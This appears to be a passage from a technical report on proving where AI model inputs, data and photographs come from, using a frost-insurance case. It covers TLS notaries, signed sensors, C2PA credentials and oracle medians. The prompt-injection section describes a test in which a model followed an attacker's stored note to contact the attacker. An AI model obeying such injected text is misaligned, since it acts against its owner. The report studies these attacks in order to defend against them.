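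| Rerun with Token-DiFR | Less than the original run | The verifier needs the weights and inputs | Its own copy of the model and a seed the provider didn't choose | A different model, lower precision, most altered outputs |
| IMMACULATE | At most 1% of capacity, plus 400 to 900 times inference per audit | Hides the weights | Intel's hardware, in the prototype | Frequent substitution or reduced precision |
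| EigenAI | Close to normal inference, plus a rerun for each challenge | Encrypts requests and outputs | TEEs, honest holders of two-thirds of the deposits, and somebody to challenge | Any difference in a challenged output |

For the insurer, the best choice depends mainly on whether the regulator may have a copy of M. If so, reruns take little computing, and the regulator could repeat all 10,000 decisions instead of a sample. If M has to stay secret, zero-knowledge proofs offer the strongest evidence, but the insurer would need a proof system that covers whole replies and photographs.

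All of these methods take the input as given. If a neighbor who knew there had been no frost challenged the Station 7 payment under EigenAI's rules, the committee would run M on the same false temperature and uphold the payment.

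## Proving where data and instructions came from

Suppose the insurer takes its temperatures from a national weather service's website instead of from stations like Station 7. On 2 May the service records −4.5 °C for the area around one orchard, and M awards €2,900. An attestation, a proof or a rerun can show the regulator that M received −4.5 °C and calculated €2,900 from it. But the figure passed through the insurer's own computer on its way to M, so the regulator has only the insurer's word that the weather service sent it.

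### Why a secure web connection leaves no evidence

The insurer's computer and the weather service's website communicate through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "s" in "https". A TLS session starts with a handshake, in which the website proves its identity with a digital signature and the two computers agree on secret keys. They use these keys to encrypt every message and attach a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum that only someone with the right key can compute. If the MAC on a message is correct and the insurer didn't write the message itself, the weather service must have written it.

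Only the insurer can rely on that reasoning, because both computers hold the same keys. The insurer could change −4.5 °C to +4.5 °C in its own copy of the session and compute a correct MAC for the altered message. A regulator who later received the session and the keys couldn't tell whether the website or the insurer had written the message. The website's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the handshake, not the pages that follow.

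Allen and colleagues mention TLS-N, a proposal for websites to sign their pages, but it works only with websites that upgrade to a modified version of TLS. Oracle developers therefore looked for ways to prove where a page came from without the website's help.

### TLSNotary and Oraclize

Dan Smidt proposed one of the first such methods, TLSNotary, on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. As TLSNotary (2025) recounts in a history of the project, banks were hostile to Bitcoin, and people who traded it privately had no good way to settle disputes. With TLSNotary, a buyer could use the bank's own website to prove that a transfer had gone through. The method adds an auditor to the connection:

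1. The user and the auditor each contribute to the session's secrets, and the auditor holds back its part.
2. The user fetches the page in encrypted form and sends the auditor a hash of it.
3. The auditor releases its part of the secret, and the user can now check and read the page.
4. The auditor signs a statement that the session took place in this order.

The user can't forge the page in step 2 without the auditor's secret, and can't replace it afterwards without changing the hash. An early description by TLSNotary compares the result to a digital signature on the web page, as long as the auditor follows the rules. An auditor that colluded with the user could release its secret early, which would let the user forge any page. To reduce this risk, the project used an auditor hosted on Amazon's cloud.

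Oraclize, an early oracle company, used TLSNotary to show that it hadn't changed the web data it delivered to smart contracts. A smart contract can't act as TLSNotary's auditor, because the auditor must keep a secret and everything on a public blockchain is visible. O'Reilly's *Proof of authenticity* describes the TLSNotary proof as an optional extra that customers had to check by hand. In a later talk, *A Provably Honest Oracle Model*, Thomas Bertani of Oraclize presented a design that added secure hardware from Intel and Qualcomm, and he promised strong guarantees that data was authentic. *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* points out that customers still depended on one company to fetch the data.

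The original TLSNotary stopped working when websites moved to TLS 1.2, which replaced the hash functions that the method relied on.

### Town Crier

Town Crier, which Hacking Distributed (2017) introduced to the public, replaces the auditor with secure hardware. A program inside an Intel SGX trusted execution environment (TEE) connects to the website, reads the page and signs the result with a key that never leaves the TEE. The session keys stay there too, so the machine's owner can't forge the website's reply. The verifier checks the hardware's attestation to confirm which program held the signing key.

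Town Crier therefore has the same weakness as other attestations. An insurer that ran it on its own server could use an attack like WireTap to sign any temperature and attribute it to the weather service. Using Town Crier to fetch private pages adds a further risk, because the program in the TEE handles passwords and page contents in readable form.

However, secure hardware can cover running the model as well as downloading the data. *πCreds* (2026), a system that uses AI to derive credentials from people's online data, does both in TEEs, so one attestation can cover both. The insurer could do the same with the temperature and M's estimate.

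### DECO

In *DECO*, Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) try to prove where data came from without secure hardware or help from the website. They first explain why it is not enough for the insurer to record its own session and prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted messages contain −4.5 °C and have correct MACs. The insurer has the keys throughout the session, so it could encrypt an invented page and produce a valid proof about that page.

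DECO therefore splits the MAC key between the insurer and the regulator until the insurer has committed to the reply. Here is how the split works with ordinary numbers, starting from 5, which is public. The website picks the secret 3 and sends 3 × 5 = 15. The insurer's secret is 2 and the regulator's is 4, so they add 2 × 5 = 10 and 4 × 5 = 20 and send the website 30.

| Party | Calculation | Result |
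|---|---|---|
| Website | 3 × 30 | 90 |
| Insurer | 2 × 15 | 30 |
| Regulator | 4 × 15 | 60 |

The website now has the session secret, 90. The insurer and the regulator hold 30 and 60, which add up to 90. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the website's secret by dividing 15 by 5. TLS instead uses points on an elliptic curve. Computers can add and multiply these points in a similar way, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication.

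The insurer and the regulator then derive the session keys through a two-party computation, a procedure that lets two parties calculate something from their secrets without showing them to each other. In the simplest version of DECO, the insurer receives the encryption key and each of them receives half of the MAC key. The rest of the session has five steps:

1. The insurer and the regulator jointly compute the MAC for the request, and the insurer sends it to the website.
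2. The website replies as it would to any visitor.
3. The insurer sends the encrypted reply to the regulator, which commits the insurer to it.
4. The regulator releases its half of the MAC key, and the insurer checks the reply.
5. The insurer reveals the temperature, or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge, such as "below −2 °C".

The insurer can't alter the reply before step 3 because it has only half of the key needed to compute a MAC. The regulator learns only what the insurer chooses to reveal in step 5.

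Revealing only part of a page allows another kind of cheating. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends the bank a message containing the words "balance: $5000", opens that message on the bank's website, and reveals only those words. The words came from the bank's server, but they aren't the customer's balance. DECO prevents this by also proving where the words appear in the page's structure. Similarly, the −4.5 °C on a weather page might be a forecast or the temperature in another town. Because the page is public, the insurer could avoid this problem by revealing all of it.

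In tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. The zero-knowledge proofs took another 3 to 13 seconds.

### Notaries and proxies

A regulator that takes part in a session can confirm for itself what the website sent, but it can't be online every time the insurer looks up a temperature. The current version of TLSNotary, which its developers have rebuilt since 2022 with ideas from DECO, lets a notary take the regulator's place. The notary doesn't see the page, but signs a commitment to it that the insurer can store and show to the regulator months later.

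The regulator now has to trust the notary not to collude with the insurer. TLSNotary's *Introduction* suggests requiring signatures from several notaries to rule this out. The reinsurer and the farmers' association, which could already be witnesses to the insurer's log, could also serve as notaries.

Splitting the keys requires sending a lot of data. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that a user who sends a 1 KB request and receives a 100 KB page would upload about 39 MB to the notary. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports that the protocol took 14.9 seconds on a cable connection and 4.0 seconds on fiber.

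A less demanding option is proxy mode, which TLSNotary (2026) now also offers. The insurer keeps the session keys, but the regulator or notary passes the encrypted messages between the insurer and the website and keeps a copy. The insurer later proves in zero knowledge what the messages contain. It can't substitute an invented reply, because the other party has the encrypted original. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker who can redirect the proxy's connection to an impostor website can fool the verifier. TLSNotary (2026) also acknowledges that the website may block a proxy that runs in a data center.

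Several companies already run services based on these methods, often under the name zkTLS. TLSNotary itself was still in development in 2026. PSE, the Ethereum Foundation lab behind it, planned the first production release for the second half of the year. PSE had paused work on TLS 1.3, so TLSNotary can't yet be used with websites that accept only that version.

### Sources that sign their own data

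The simplest proof comes from a first-party oracle, a source that signs its own data. If the weather service signed each reading together with its place and time, the regulator could check the signature years later without a notary or secure hardware. Airnode, software from a company called API3, lets any organization supply data directly to blockchains this way.

The difficulty is persuading the source to cooperate. The review of blockchain oracles notes that nobody can force an organization to provide data. Zhang and colleagues add that a source that signs its own data can decide what users may export and can refuse requests it dislikes. A national weather service has little reason to hide frost, but it may not see the need to set up a signing system for one insurer.

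| Method | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust, besides the source | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLSNotary as Oraclize used it | The website sent this page | The auditor | Stopped working with TLS 1.2 |
| Town Crier | The website sent this page to an attested program | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | Physical attacks |
| DECO and current TLSNotary | The website sent this page, or part of it | Nobody if the verifier takes part, otherwise the notary | Heavy data use |
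| Proxy mode | The same | The network between proxy and website, and any third party that runs the proxy | Websites may block the proxy |
| First-party oracle | The source signed this data | Nobody | The source must cooperate |

Station 7 was a first-party oracle too, and its signature on the false −3.5 °C was valid.

### VET and proofs for AI agents

An AI agent often runs on one company's computer and calls models and data services that other companies provide. The company running the agent, called the host, can change the agent's prompts, swap its model or invent its answers. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) report in *VET Your Agent* that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Their framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), lets outsiders check an agent's outputs without trusting the host.

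Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools, with instructions for verifying the output of each. The document's hash serves as the agent's identity. The document is much like the insurer's manifest, but adds the verification instructions. For a model, it might include the model's name and web address, the hashes of the programs that write requests and read replies, and a notary's public key.

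For every call to the model, the host uses TLSNotary to produce what Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof. The verifier checks that the notary signed the session, that the request and reply fit the listed programs, and that the agent's output matches the reply.

A Web Proof identifies which company answered a request more reliably than it identifies which model did. The sample document lists the model as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, one of the dated names whose fingerprints varied in Ristea and Mavroudis's test. The proof would show that OpenAI's server answered a request for that name, but not which configuration produced the answer.

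Grigor and colleagues used VET to build a trading agent, VeriTrade. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from the betting site Polymarket, gets a trading decision from Claude Haiku 4.5, and trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. The requests to Claude contain a secret access key and may contain private prompts, so VeriTrade uses Web Proofs for them. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average. The market data is public, so VeriTrade fetches it through a TEE, as Town Crier does, because this is faster than using Web Proofs.

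The abstract puts the overhead of Web Proofs at "typically under 3×" compared with calling the model directly. The measurements show that this depends heavily on the length of the conversation:

| Model | Direct call | First message with proof | 32nd message with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s (1.93×) |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s (3.67×) |
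| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s (6.70×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s (7.89×) |

By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long. The agent resends the whole conversation with each message, so the proofs have to cover more and more text. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarizing older messages to limit this.

A frost claim needs only one message, but the size of the photographs would be a problem if another company hosted M. TLSNotary estimates about 10 MB of extra upload for each kilobyte the user sends, so one 2 MB photograph would add about 20 GB. The notaries in the VET tests accepted at most 64 KB per session. The insurer could use Web Proofs for temperatures but would need another method for the photographs.

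*TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a design for services that route agents' requests to models. It rejects existing notary methods because some would let the router read the request and others couldn't assemble the request properly. It also finds that proxy methods don't support billing by usage.

VET explicitly assumes that every outside service "behaves according to its specified interface". Its mathematics builds in the same assumption. A proof for a tool shows only that a request x and a reply r belong to the set {(x, r) | r = tool(x)}, meaning that r is what the tool returned for x. If CoinGecko returned a wrong price, the pair would still belong to the set, and every check on the resulting trade would pass. This is the oracle problem again. Zhang and colleagues make the same assumption for DECO: "We assume an honest server".

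VET also does not cover collusion between the host and a service. If the insurer ran the website that published the temperatures, it could publish false figures and then prove that they came from that website. The regulator therefore has to check who controls a website as well as its name.

Even when the services are honest, a host can choose which results to show. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent a host from withholding outputs or presenting an old proof as new. If the weather service revised its figures during the day, the insurer could look them up every hour and submit whichever proof led to the lowest payout.

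### Hostile instructions from genuine sources

A language model reads its instructions and its data as a single text, called its context. An agent's context can include the operator's instructions, notes from earlier sessions, tool results, and documents. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material the model is only supposed to read, and the model follows them. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a security framework for agents, attributes this weakness to the lack of a clear boundary in the context between trusted instructions and outside material.

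Proof of origin doesn't prevent prompt injection. A farmer's letter might contain an instruction for the model to treat the crop as a total loss, and if the farmer signed the letter, the signature is still valid. A signature check would catch forged context, which is a different danger. For example, somebody with access to the agent's memory could add a note saying that a surveyor had already confirmed the damage.

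A2AS includes signatures on inputs, but it also puts tags around outside material and adds written warnings, which work only if the model follows them. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, tested such a warning from the open-source agent OpenClaw. They gave a model a stored note, marked as untrusted, that came from an attacker's email, along with a harmless request from the owner that referred to the note. In 19 of 20 trials, the model scheduled a task that would contact the attacker's address. The test was small and covered one unnamed model, but it is a good reason not to rely on warnings alone.

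### Authenticated context

In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) leave the model unchanged and check what it tries to do. The agent signs each instruction, and every instruction that the model derives from it carries the signatures of the previous instruction and of the user's original request. A derived instruction can have fewer permissions than the previous one but never more. If the original request lets the agent read one claim file and the weather data, a sentence hidden in the file can't give it access to other farmers' bank details.

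The agent's memory is a hash chain, like the insurer's log:

new hash = SHA-256(old hash ‖ signature on the request ‖ result)

A forged note about a surveyor would break the chain, because no signed request produced it. Each request also carries a sequence number, so nobody can reuse an old request.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. The categories include injected instructions, forged memories, replayed requests, and chains of harmless steps that lead to a forbidden one. But they describe only a representative attack for each category and leave the full evaluation for later appendices, so the result is little evidence of how well the system would resist attackers who study it and adapt.

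They acknowledge that somebody has to write the permissions, and that the system enforces bad ones as strictly as good ones. The signatures and hash chains also "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". This is a serious gap for the insurer because M has permission to estimate 100% damage, so a letter that leads it to do so breaks no rule.

### Provenance tags that follow the data

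Maloyan and Namiot's own defense tracks where everything in the agent's context came from. Each item gets a tag with the channel, person and device it arrived from. When the agent combines several items, the result carries all their tags:

tags(result) = tags(item 1) ∪ tags(item 2) ∪ … ∪ tags(item n)

The rule also applies to the model's own text, so the model can't remove a tag by paraphrasing an email. A program called a gate, which runs outside the model, checks the tags before the agent does anything with lasting effects, such as sending a message or scheduling a task. It lets the action through only if every tag is trusted or the owner has approved that exact action on a separate device. This matters most for slow attacks, where the agent stores a stranger's message and acts on it weeks later.

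The evidence so far mostly concerns whether the software follows its rules. In simulated runs, the gate blocked the delayed attack and allowed a task that came only from the owner. But 13 of the project's 42 tests only confirm that OpenClaw's source code contains the lines the paper cites, and the prototype monitors the agent at only five of the ten points the design requires. Maloyan and Namiot have planned larger trials, including a measurement of how much the gate interferes with ordinary work.

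The gate would greatly hinder the insurer. Every damage estimate depends on a farmer's photographs, so every payment would carry the farmer's tag, and an employee would have to approve all 10,000. If the insurer marked farmers as trusted instead, the gate would no longer protect the insurer from them.

A more flexible approach is to restrict what untrusted data can influence. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby and Gordon (2026) built a small programming language for agents that labels every value and passes the labels on at each step. Developers can use a separate conversation with the model to handle untrusted material. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It was about as useful as an agent protected by CaMeL, a leading earlier defense, with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. Switching them on halved CaMeL's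 usefulness.

The insurer could have one copy of the model, without access to tools, read the farmer's letter and photographs and return only a number from 0 to 100. A hostile sentence could distort that number and cost the insurer at most €4,000, but it couldn't change the bank account or affect another farmer's claim. No tag can separate legitimate influence from manipulation here, because both come from the same farmer, whose evidence the insurer needs.

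### What the insurer can prove about −4.5 °C

With a notary's signature and an authenticated context, the insurer could prove that the weather service's website sent −4.5 °C for that area and hour, and that nobody changed the figure before M used it. This would not prove that the temperature in the orchard was −4.5 °C. Someone may have tampered with the service's thermometer, or the service may have published an error. The figure could also be a correct average for the area even if the orchard, on a south-facing slope, stayed above freezing.

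The proof is still useful because it rules out the insurer as the source of a false temperature. It also lets the insurer replace the word "genuine" in its claim with a verifiable statement that every temperature is the one the named weather service showed at noon the next day for the orchard's area and hour, with signatures from two of three named notaries. The fixed time stops the insurer from choosing among revised figures. But if an orchard in a hollow froze while the service reported +1 °C for the area, the farmer would receive nothing even though the insurer's claim was true. The policy would need a separate rule for disputing the published temperature.

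## Securing the sensor or camera that takes the measurement

A notary can confirm what temperature the weather service's website sent, but not what the thermometer in the field measured. Similarly, the farmer could have edited the photographs before uploading them. To trace the data back to the device, the insurer can use thermometers and cameras that sign data as they record it.

### How a device signs a measurement

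Suppose the insurer replaces Station 7 with a station built for this purpose. It would work like this:

1. In the factory, a protected chip inside the station creates a pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the chip.
2. The maker signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to a station of this model with this serial number.
3. Whenever the station starts, it checks the maker's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. If someone has installed different firmware, the chip refuses to sign anything.
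4. When the station takes a reading, the firmware adds the time, the position and the serial number, and the chip signs the whole record.
5. The verifier checks the record with the station's public key, and the certificate with the maker's.

Without the protected chip, a thief could copy the key and sign temperatures on a laptop. Without signed firmware, someone could install a program that uses the chip to sign any figure. Without the certificate, a farmer could create a pair of keys at home and pass them off as a weather station's.

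The time and place in the record are less reliable, because the station's clock may be wrong and a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellite signals that the station uses to find its position. As in remote attestation, the insurer can send the station a nonce just before the reading. If an outside service timestamps the signed record just afterward, the station must have signed it between those two moments. To confirm the place, someone can visit the station and note its serial number. This doesn't work for a camera, because its owner can carry it anywhere.

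### What a valid Content Credential asserts

The main standard for signing photographs is *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A credential has three parts. Assertions are statements about the image, such as which device took it and how it was edited. A claim groups the assertions together, and a claim signature covers the claim. C2PA calls the whole package a manifest, which is different from the insurer's manifest of the files that make up M.

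In C2PA's example, a camera records details about itself, a thumbnail, and hashes that tie the credential to the photograph. It then signs the claim and embeds everything in the image file. A verifier later checks the signature, the hashes, and that the signer's certificate came from an authority on C2PA's approved list.

If these checks pass, the holder of a certified key made these assertions about this exact image. The checks don't establish that the assertions are true. C2PA describes the assertions as "trust signals" that can help a person judge an image.

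A picture with a valid credential may still have been altered with AI. The opening picture in heise online's photography column *Photo news*, which shows penguins in a desert, combines a real photograph with AI processing, and its credential discloses this. The insurer therefore has to read the credential as well as validate it. It should look for the manifest of the device that first created the image, which C2PA calls the origin, and for any later edits. A missing credential is not suspicious in itself. In autumn 2025 heise online described the system as still little used, so an insurer that insisted on credentials would probably turn away many honest farmers.

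### Three ways a signed measurement can mislead

| Failure | Example at a weather station | What cryptography can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the key | A thief signs −3.5 °C on a laptop | Keep the key in a chip, and revoke the certificate after a theft |
| The device signs something it did not measure | Someone disconnects the thermometer and feeds the electronics a false signal | Block replacement firmware, but not false signals or faults in the maker's own firmware |
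| The device correctly measures a staged scene | Someone packs ice around the thermometer | Nothing |

Cryptography deals best with stolen keys. If every device has its own key, a thief who extracts one can imitate only that device, and the maker can revoke its certificate. C2PA also uses trusted timestamps, so a revocation can apply only to signatures made after a certain date and leave older photographs valid. But attackers can still compromise a protected chip. The attacks on Intel's server processors required physical access, which anyone who owns a camera or keeps a weather station in an orchard already has.

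### A Nikon camera that signed images it had not captured

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera. The update let customers request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which could then attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon suspended the service nine days later.

Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Nikon Z6IIIs, found a flaw in one of the camera's shooting modes. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, his certified camera signed an image that came almost entirely from his other camera, which had no certificate. In the following weeks, he got the certified camera to sign an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, not a photograph of the picture on a screen.

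Horshack used Nikon's own firmware and a genuine certificate, without stealing a key, so a check of the firmware's signature would have passed. Signed firmware protects a verifier from other people's software but not from the maker's mistakes. Michael Hußmann of the magazine Docma, quoted by heise online, argues that a camera can securely document an image's creation only when it stores the file. Later steps can record what happens to the image, but they cannot correct a false record of how it was created.

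Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told customers in an email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, that the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Honest photographers lost their evidence too, because the signatures on their pictures were no different from the one on the fake pug picture.

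Even so, the revocation didn't reach every camera or checking tool. A camera kept its certificate, and could keep signing, until its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud. Revoking a certificate also doesn't change the image or its signature, so the signature still passes the mathematical check, and a tool has to look up separately whether the certificate has been revoked. C2PA's software included code for this lookup, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools didn't run it by default. When Horshack switched it on, his false images failed the check. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking tool, to make it the default.

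C2PA's rules also let the signer fetch the certificate's status when signing, so the verifier needn't look it up later. But this wouldn't help with a flaw discovered afterwards. A false image signed in early September could carry an accurate record that its certificate was valid that day.

Heise online said nobody should accept photographs from a Z6III with firmware 2.00, and C2PA's members should test one another's new firmware for such gaps. It thought the damage was probably small because few people used the system.

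Nikon had still not restored the service in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). The camera's next listed update came in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for exposure and autofocus but none for the authenticity function.

If the insurer accepts signed photographs, its rules should require a revocation check on the day it pays. The regulator should repeat the check when it reviews the file, since the camera's maker may discover a flaw in the meantime.

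### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

The betting site Polymarket lets people bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until April 2026 it settled these bets with readings from a single sensor that belongs to the national weather service, Météo-France, and stands near the perimeter of Charles de Gaulle airport. That month the sensor recorded two sudden rises in temperature, both in the evening.

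| | 6 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier readings | About 18 °C all afternoon | A high of 18.8 °C, then a fall to 16.9 °C |
| Sudden rise | About 4 °C, to 22 °C | 5 °C in 12 minutes, to 21.9 °C |
| Reported winnings of one user | $14,000 | About $20,000 |

The winnings in the table come from *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim). Other reports give different amounts. *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports that one user made a profit of almost €30,000 on 6 April. For 15 April, NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a user staked $119 and made $21,398. The stake was about 20 times the user's typical bet, and the user later deleted the account.

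Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first rise that same evening and flagged the second too. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs the company HD Rain, also alerted Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) explains that Hallali watches this station because HD Rain certifies parametric insurance there. Such policies pay out when a measurement crosses a set limit, with no proof of loss, so a false reading could trigger an insurance payment as well as settle a bet. The analytics company Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike on 15 April.

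Météo-France's technicians examined the data and inspected the station. The agency then filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that it had acted on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. On 19 April Polymarket began using a sensor at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, but it did not cancel the earlier bets or refund the losers.

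The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). ANJ, the French gambling regulator, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on 16 July. Its legal ground was the promotion of illegal gambling, but it also mentioned the weather bets and wrote that sensors "may have been hacked". Polymarket (2026) responded that it was talking to the cybercrime unit and would contest the block. In August it announced that it had gone to court, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026). That case concerns the block and won't settle what happened to the sensor.

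The abnormal readings and the winning bets are well documented, and Météo-France's physical findings make tampering likely. Nobody has publicly established who did it or how. The popular story about a battery-powered hairdryer comes from speculation on weather and betting forums, where others suggested a lighter.

Hallali said that humidity fell abruptly at about the same time as the temperature rose on 15 April. If air warms from 16.9 °C to 21.9 °C and its moisture stays the same, its relative humidity falls by about a quarter, for instance from 60% to 44%. Changing only the temperature figure in a computer wouldn't have lowered the humidity reading, so real heat at the station is the more likely explanation, but the humidity readings don't show where the heat came from.

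If so, a signing chip would have made no difference to the bets. The sensor would have measured the warm air correctly, and the chip would have signed the 21.9 °C reading. A valid signature would only have helped investigators rule out a change to the data after it left the station.

### Making a staged measurement harder

The obvious defense is to keep people away from the instrument. An important site isn't necessarily well guarded. Pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the Paris station's readings, yet somebody apparently interfered with it twice in nine days. The protection should also match the money at stake. The two Paris bets attracted about $1.4 million in total. If 100 orchards depended on Station 7, one false frost reading could cost the insurer up to €400,000, which would justify a fence, a camera pointed at the thermometer and an alarm on its housing. Neither the farmers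 nor the insurer should hold the key to the gate, because both can profit from a false reading.

Inspection can find signs of tampering that a signature can't, as Météo-France's did, but it usually comes after the event. The second rise in Paris came nine days after enthusiasts had flagged the first, and Polymarket took another four days to change stations. By then the bets were final. The insurer could do better by holding back payments that depend on a suspicious reading until somebody has visited the station. The visit has to happen soon, because ice packed around a thermometer may melt by noon.

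Software can flag suspicious readings automatically, but a simple limit on the temperature would have missed both Paris spikes. The station's *Fiche climatologique*, a sheet of climate statistics, gives an average daily high of 15.8 °C for April and a record of 28.6 °C, so 22 °C is warm but quite possible. A limit on the rate of change works better. A rule that flagged any change of more than 2 °C in 12 minutes would have caught the 5 °C jump on 15 April. It would also have caught the 4 °C rise on 6 April, if Mealha is right that it took 12 minutes.

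Someone who knew the rule could warm the sensor more gradually, but raising the temperature by 5 °C would take at least half an hour. The false frost at Station 7 required a change of the same size, from +1.5 °C to −3.5 °C. A longer visit gives a guard or a camera more time to notice the intruder. A cold front can also change the temperature quickly, so the rule should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection. Comparing the reading with those from nearby stations can help reviewers tell whether the change was real.

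The simplest way to fake a photograph with a certified camera is to point it at a screen or a print. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses depth information, which Sony says can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. Because this is Sony's account of its own product, the insurer should test it on real branches and on pictures of branches before relying on it.

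Motion data could provide a similar check. If a farmer moves a phone sideways, nearby twigs shift across the picture more than distant trees do, but everything in a flat print shifts together. The insurer's app could record a short burst of pictures and the phone's motion readings, then compare them.

Heise online argues that photographing a screen isn't enough to defeat Content Credentials, because they can also record who took the picture, where and when. If they showed that a stranger took a picture of the US president in a German village, few people would believe it. These details offer less protection against a farmer, who can hold a print of frosted blossom up to the camera in the right orchard on the right morning.

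Depth and motion checks also can't detect a scene staged with real objects. A farmer could damage real blossom with a blowtorch, or photograph a neighbor's trees from across the boundary. In the Station 7 claim, the farmer didn't need to stage anything. The blossom was real, three-dimensional and brown, and only the cause given in the claim was wrong. To discover this, the insurer would have to send someone who can tell frost damage from disease.

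## Comparing several sources of the same fact

Packing ice around the thermometer at Station 7 changes one reading, but the neighboring stations still measure the actual air temperature. If the insurer checks several stations before it pays, a forger has to tamper with several thermometers on the same night. Blockchain developers protect price data in a similar way, using decentralized oracle networks. Each network is a group of separately run computers, called nodes, that each look up the same fact and combine their answers into one.

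### Why oracle networks take a median

Suppose five stations surround an orchard on a night of light frost. Four of them report −0.4, −0.6, −0.5 and −0.3 °C, and a forger changes the fifth reading to −4.5 °C. The mean is −1.26 °C, which is colder than any of the genuine readings. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is −0.5 °C. If the forger chose −45 °C instead, the mean would fall to −9.36 °C and the median would stay the same.

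The median fails only when the forger controls most of the stations:

| Forged stations | Readings in order (°C) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.5, −0.6, **−0.5**, −0.4, −0.3 | −1.26 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −4.5, −4.5, **−0.6**, −0.5, −0.4 | −2.10 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −4.5, −4.5, **−4.5**, −0.6, −0.5 | −2.92 | −4.5 |

As long as fewer than half of the reports are false, the median lies within the range of the honest ones. If it were lower than every honest report, then the median and everything below it would be false, and that is at least half of the list. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Is Not Enough*, prove this for Chainlink, the largest oracle provider. Chainlink (2020) describes three stages behind each of its prices:

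1. Data companies collect prices from many exchanges and combine them, for instance by giving more weight to exchanges with more trading.
2. Each node takes the median of several data companies' figures, so one faulty company can't mislead it.
3. The network takes the median of the nodes' answers once enough have replied, such as 14 out of 21.

Chainlink's current protocol allows for fewer faulty nodes than the median alone would. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that fewer than a third are faulty, which means at most 10 of the 31 nodes that report the price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Because some nodes may never respond, the network can go ahead with 21 reports. If the 10 missing nodes were honest but slow, 10 of the 21 reports could be false, which is still under half. *DORA* (2023) proposes a protocol that looks for a cluster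 of reports close together and needs only a simple honest majority.

Zhai and colleagues examined 84,097 lists of ether prices that Chainlink's nodes reported between 2021 and 2025. In one list, 29 nodes reported between $3,862 and $3,892, and the other two reported about $27 billion. Taking the mean would have valued one ether at roughly $1.7 billion, but the median was within the range of the 29 reports despite the two errors.

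The guarantee is weaker when honest reports disagree. During one burst of volatile trading, they ranged from $3,077 to $3,510, a gap of 13% of the price. In simulations with the historical data, 10 colluding nodes could move the median by up to 8.47% while keeping it within the range of honest reports.

Whoever collects the reports can also influence the result. In each round of Chainlink's protocol, one node gathers the others' answers, and Zhai and colleagues point out that this node could drop up to 10 of them and claim that they never arrived. The insurer would always be the one collecting the reports. If five stations in hilly country reported −4, −3, −1, 0 and +1 °C, the median would be −1 °C, but the insurer could raise it to 0 °C by leaving out the two coldest readings. It should therefore name the stations in its manifest before the season, log every signed reading it receives, and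 record any that fail to arrive.

### Shared causes of failure

Five stations protect the insurer well only if they fail independently. Suppose each gives a false reading on 5% of nights. The chance that at least three of them do so on the same night is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

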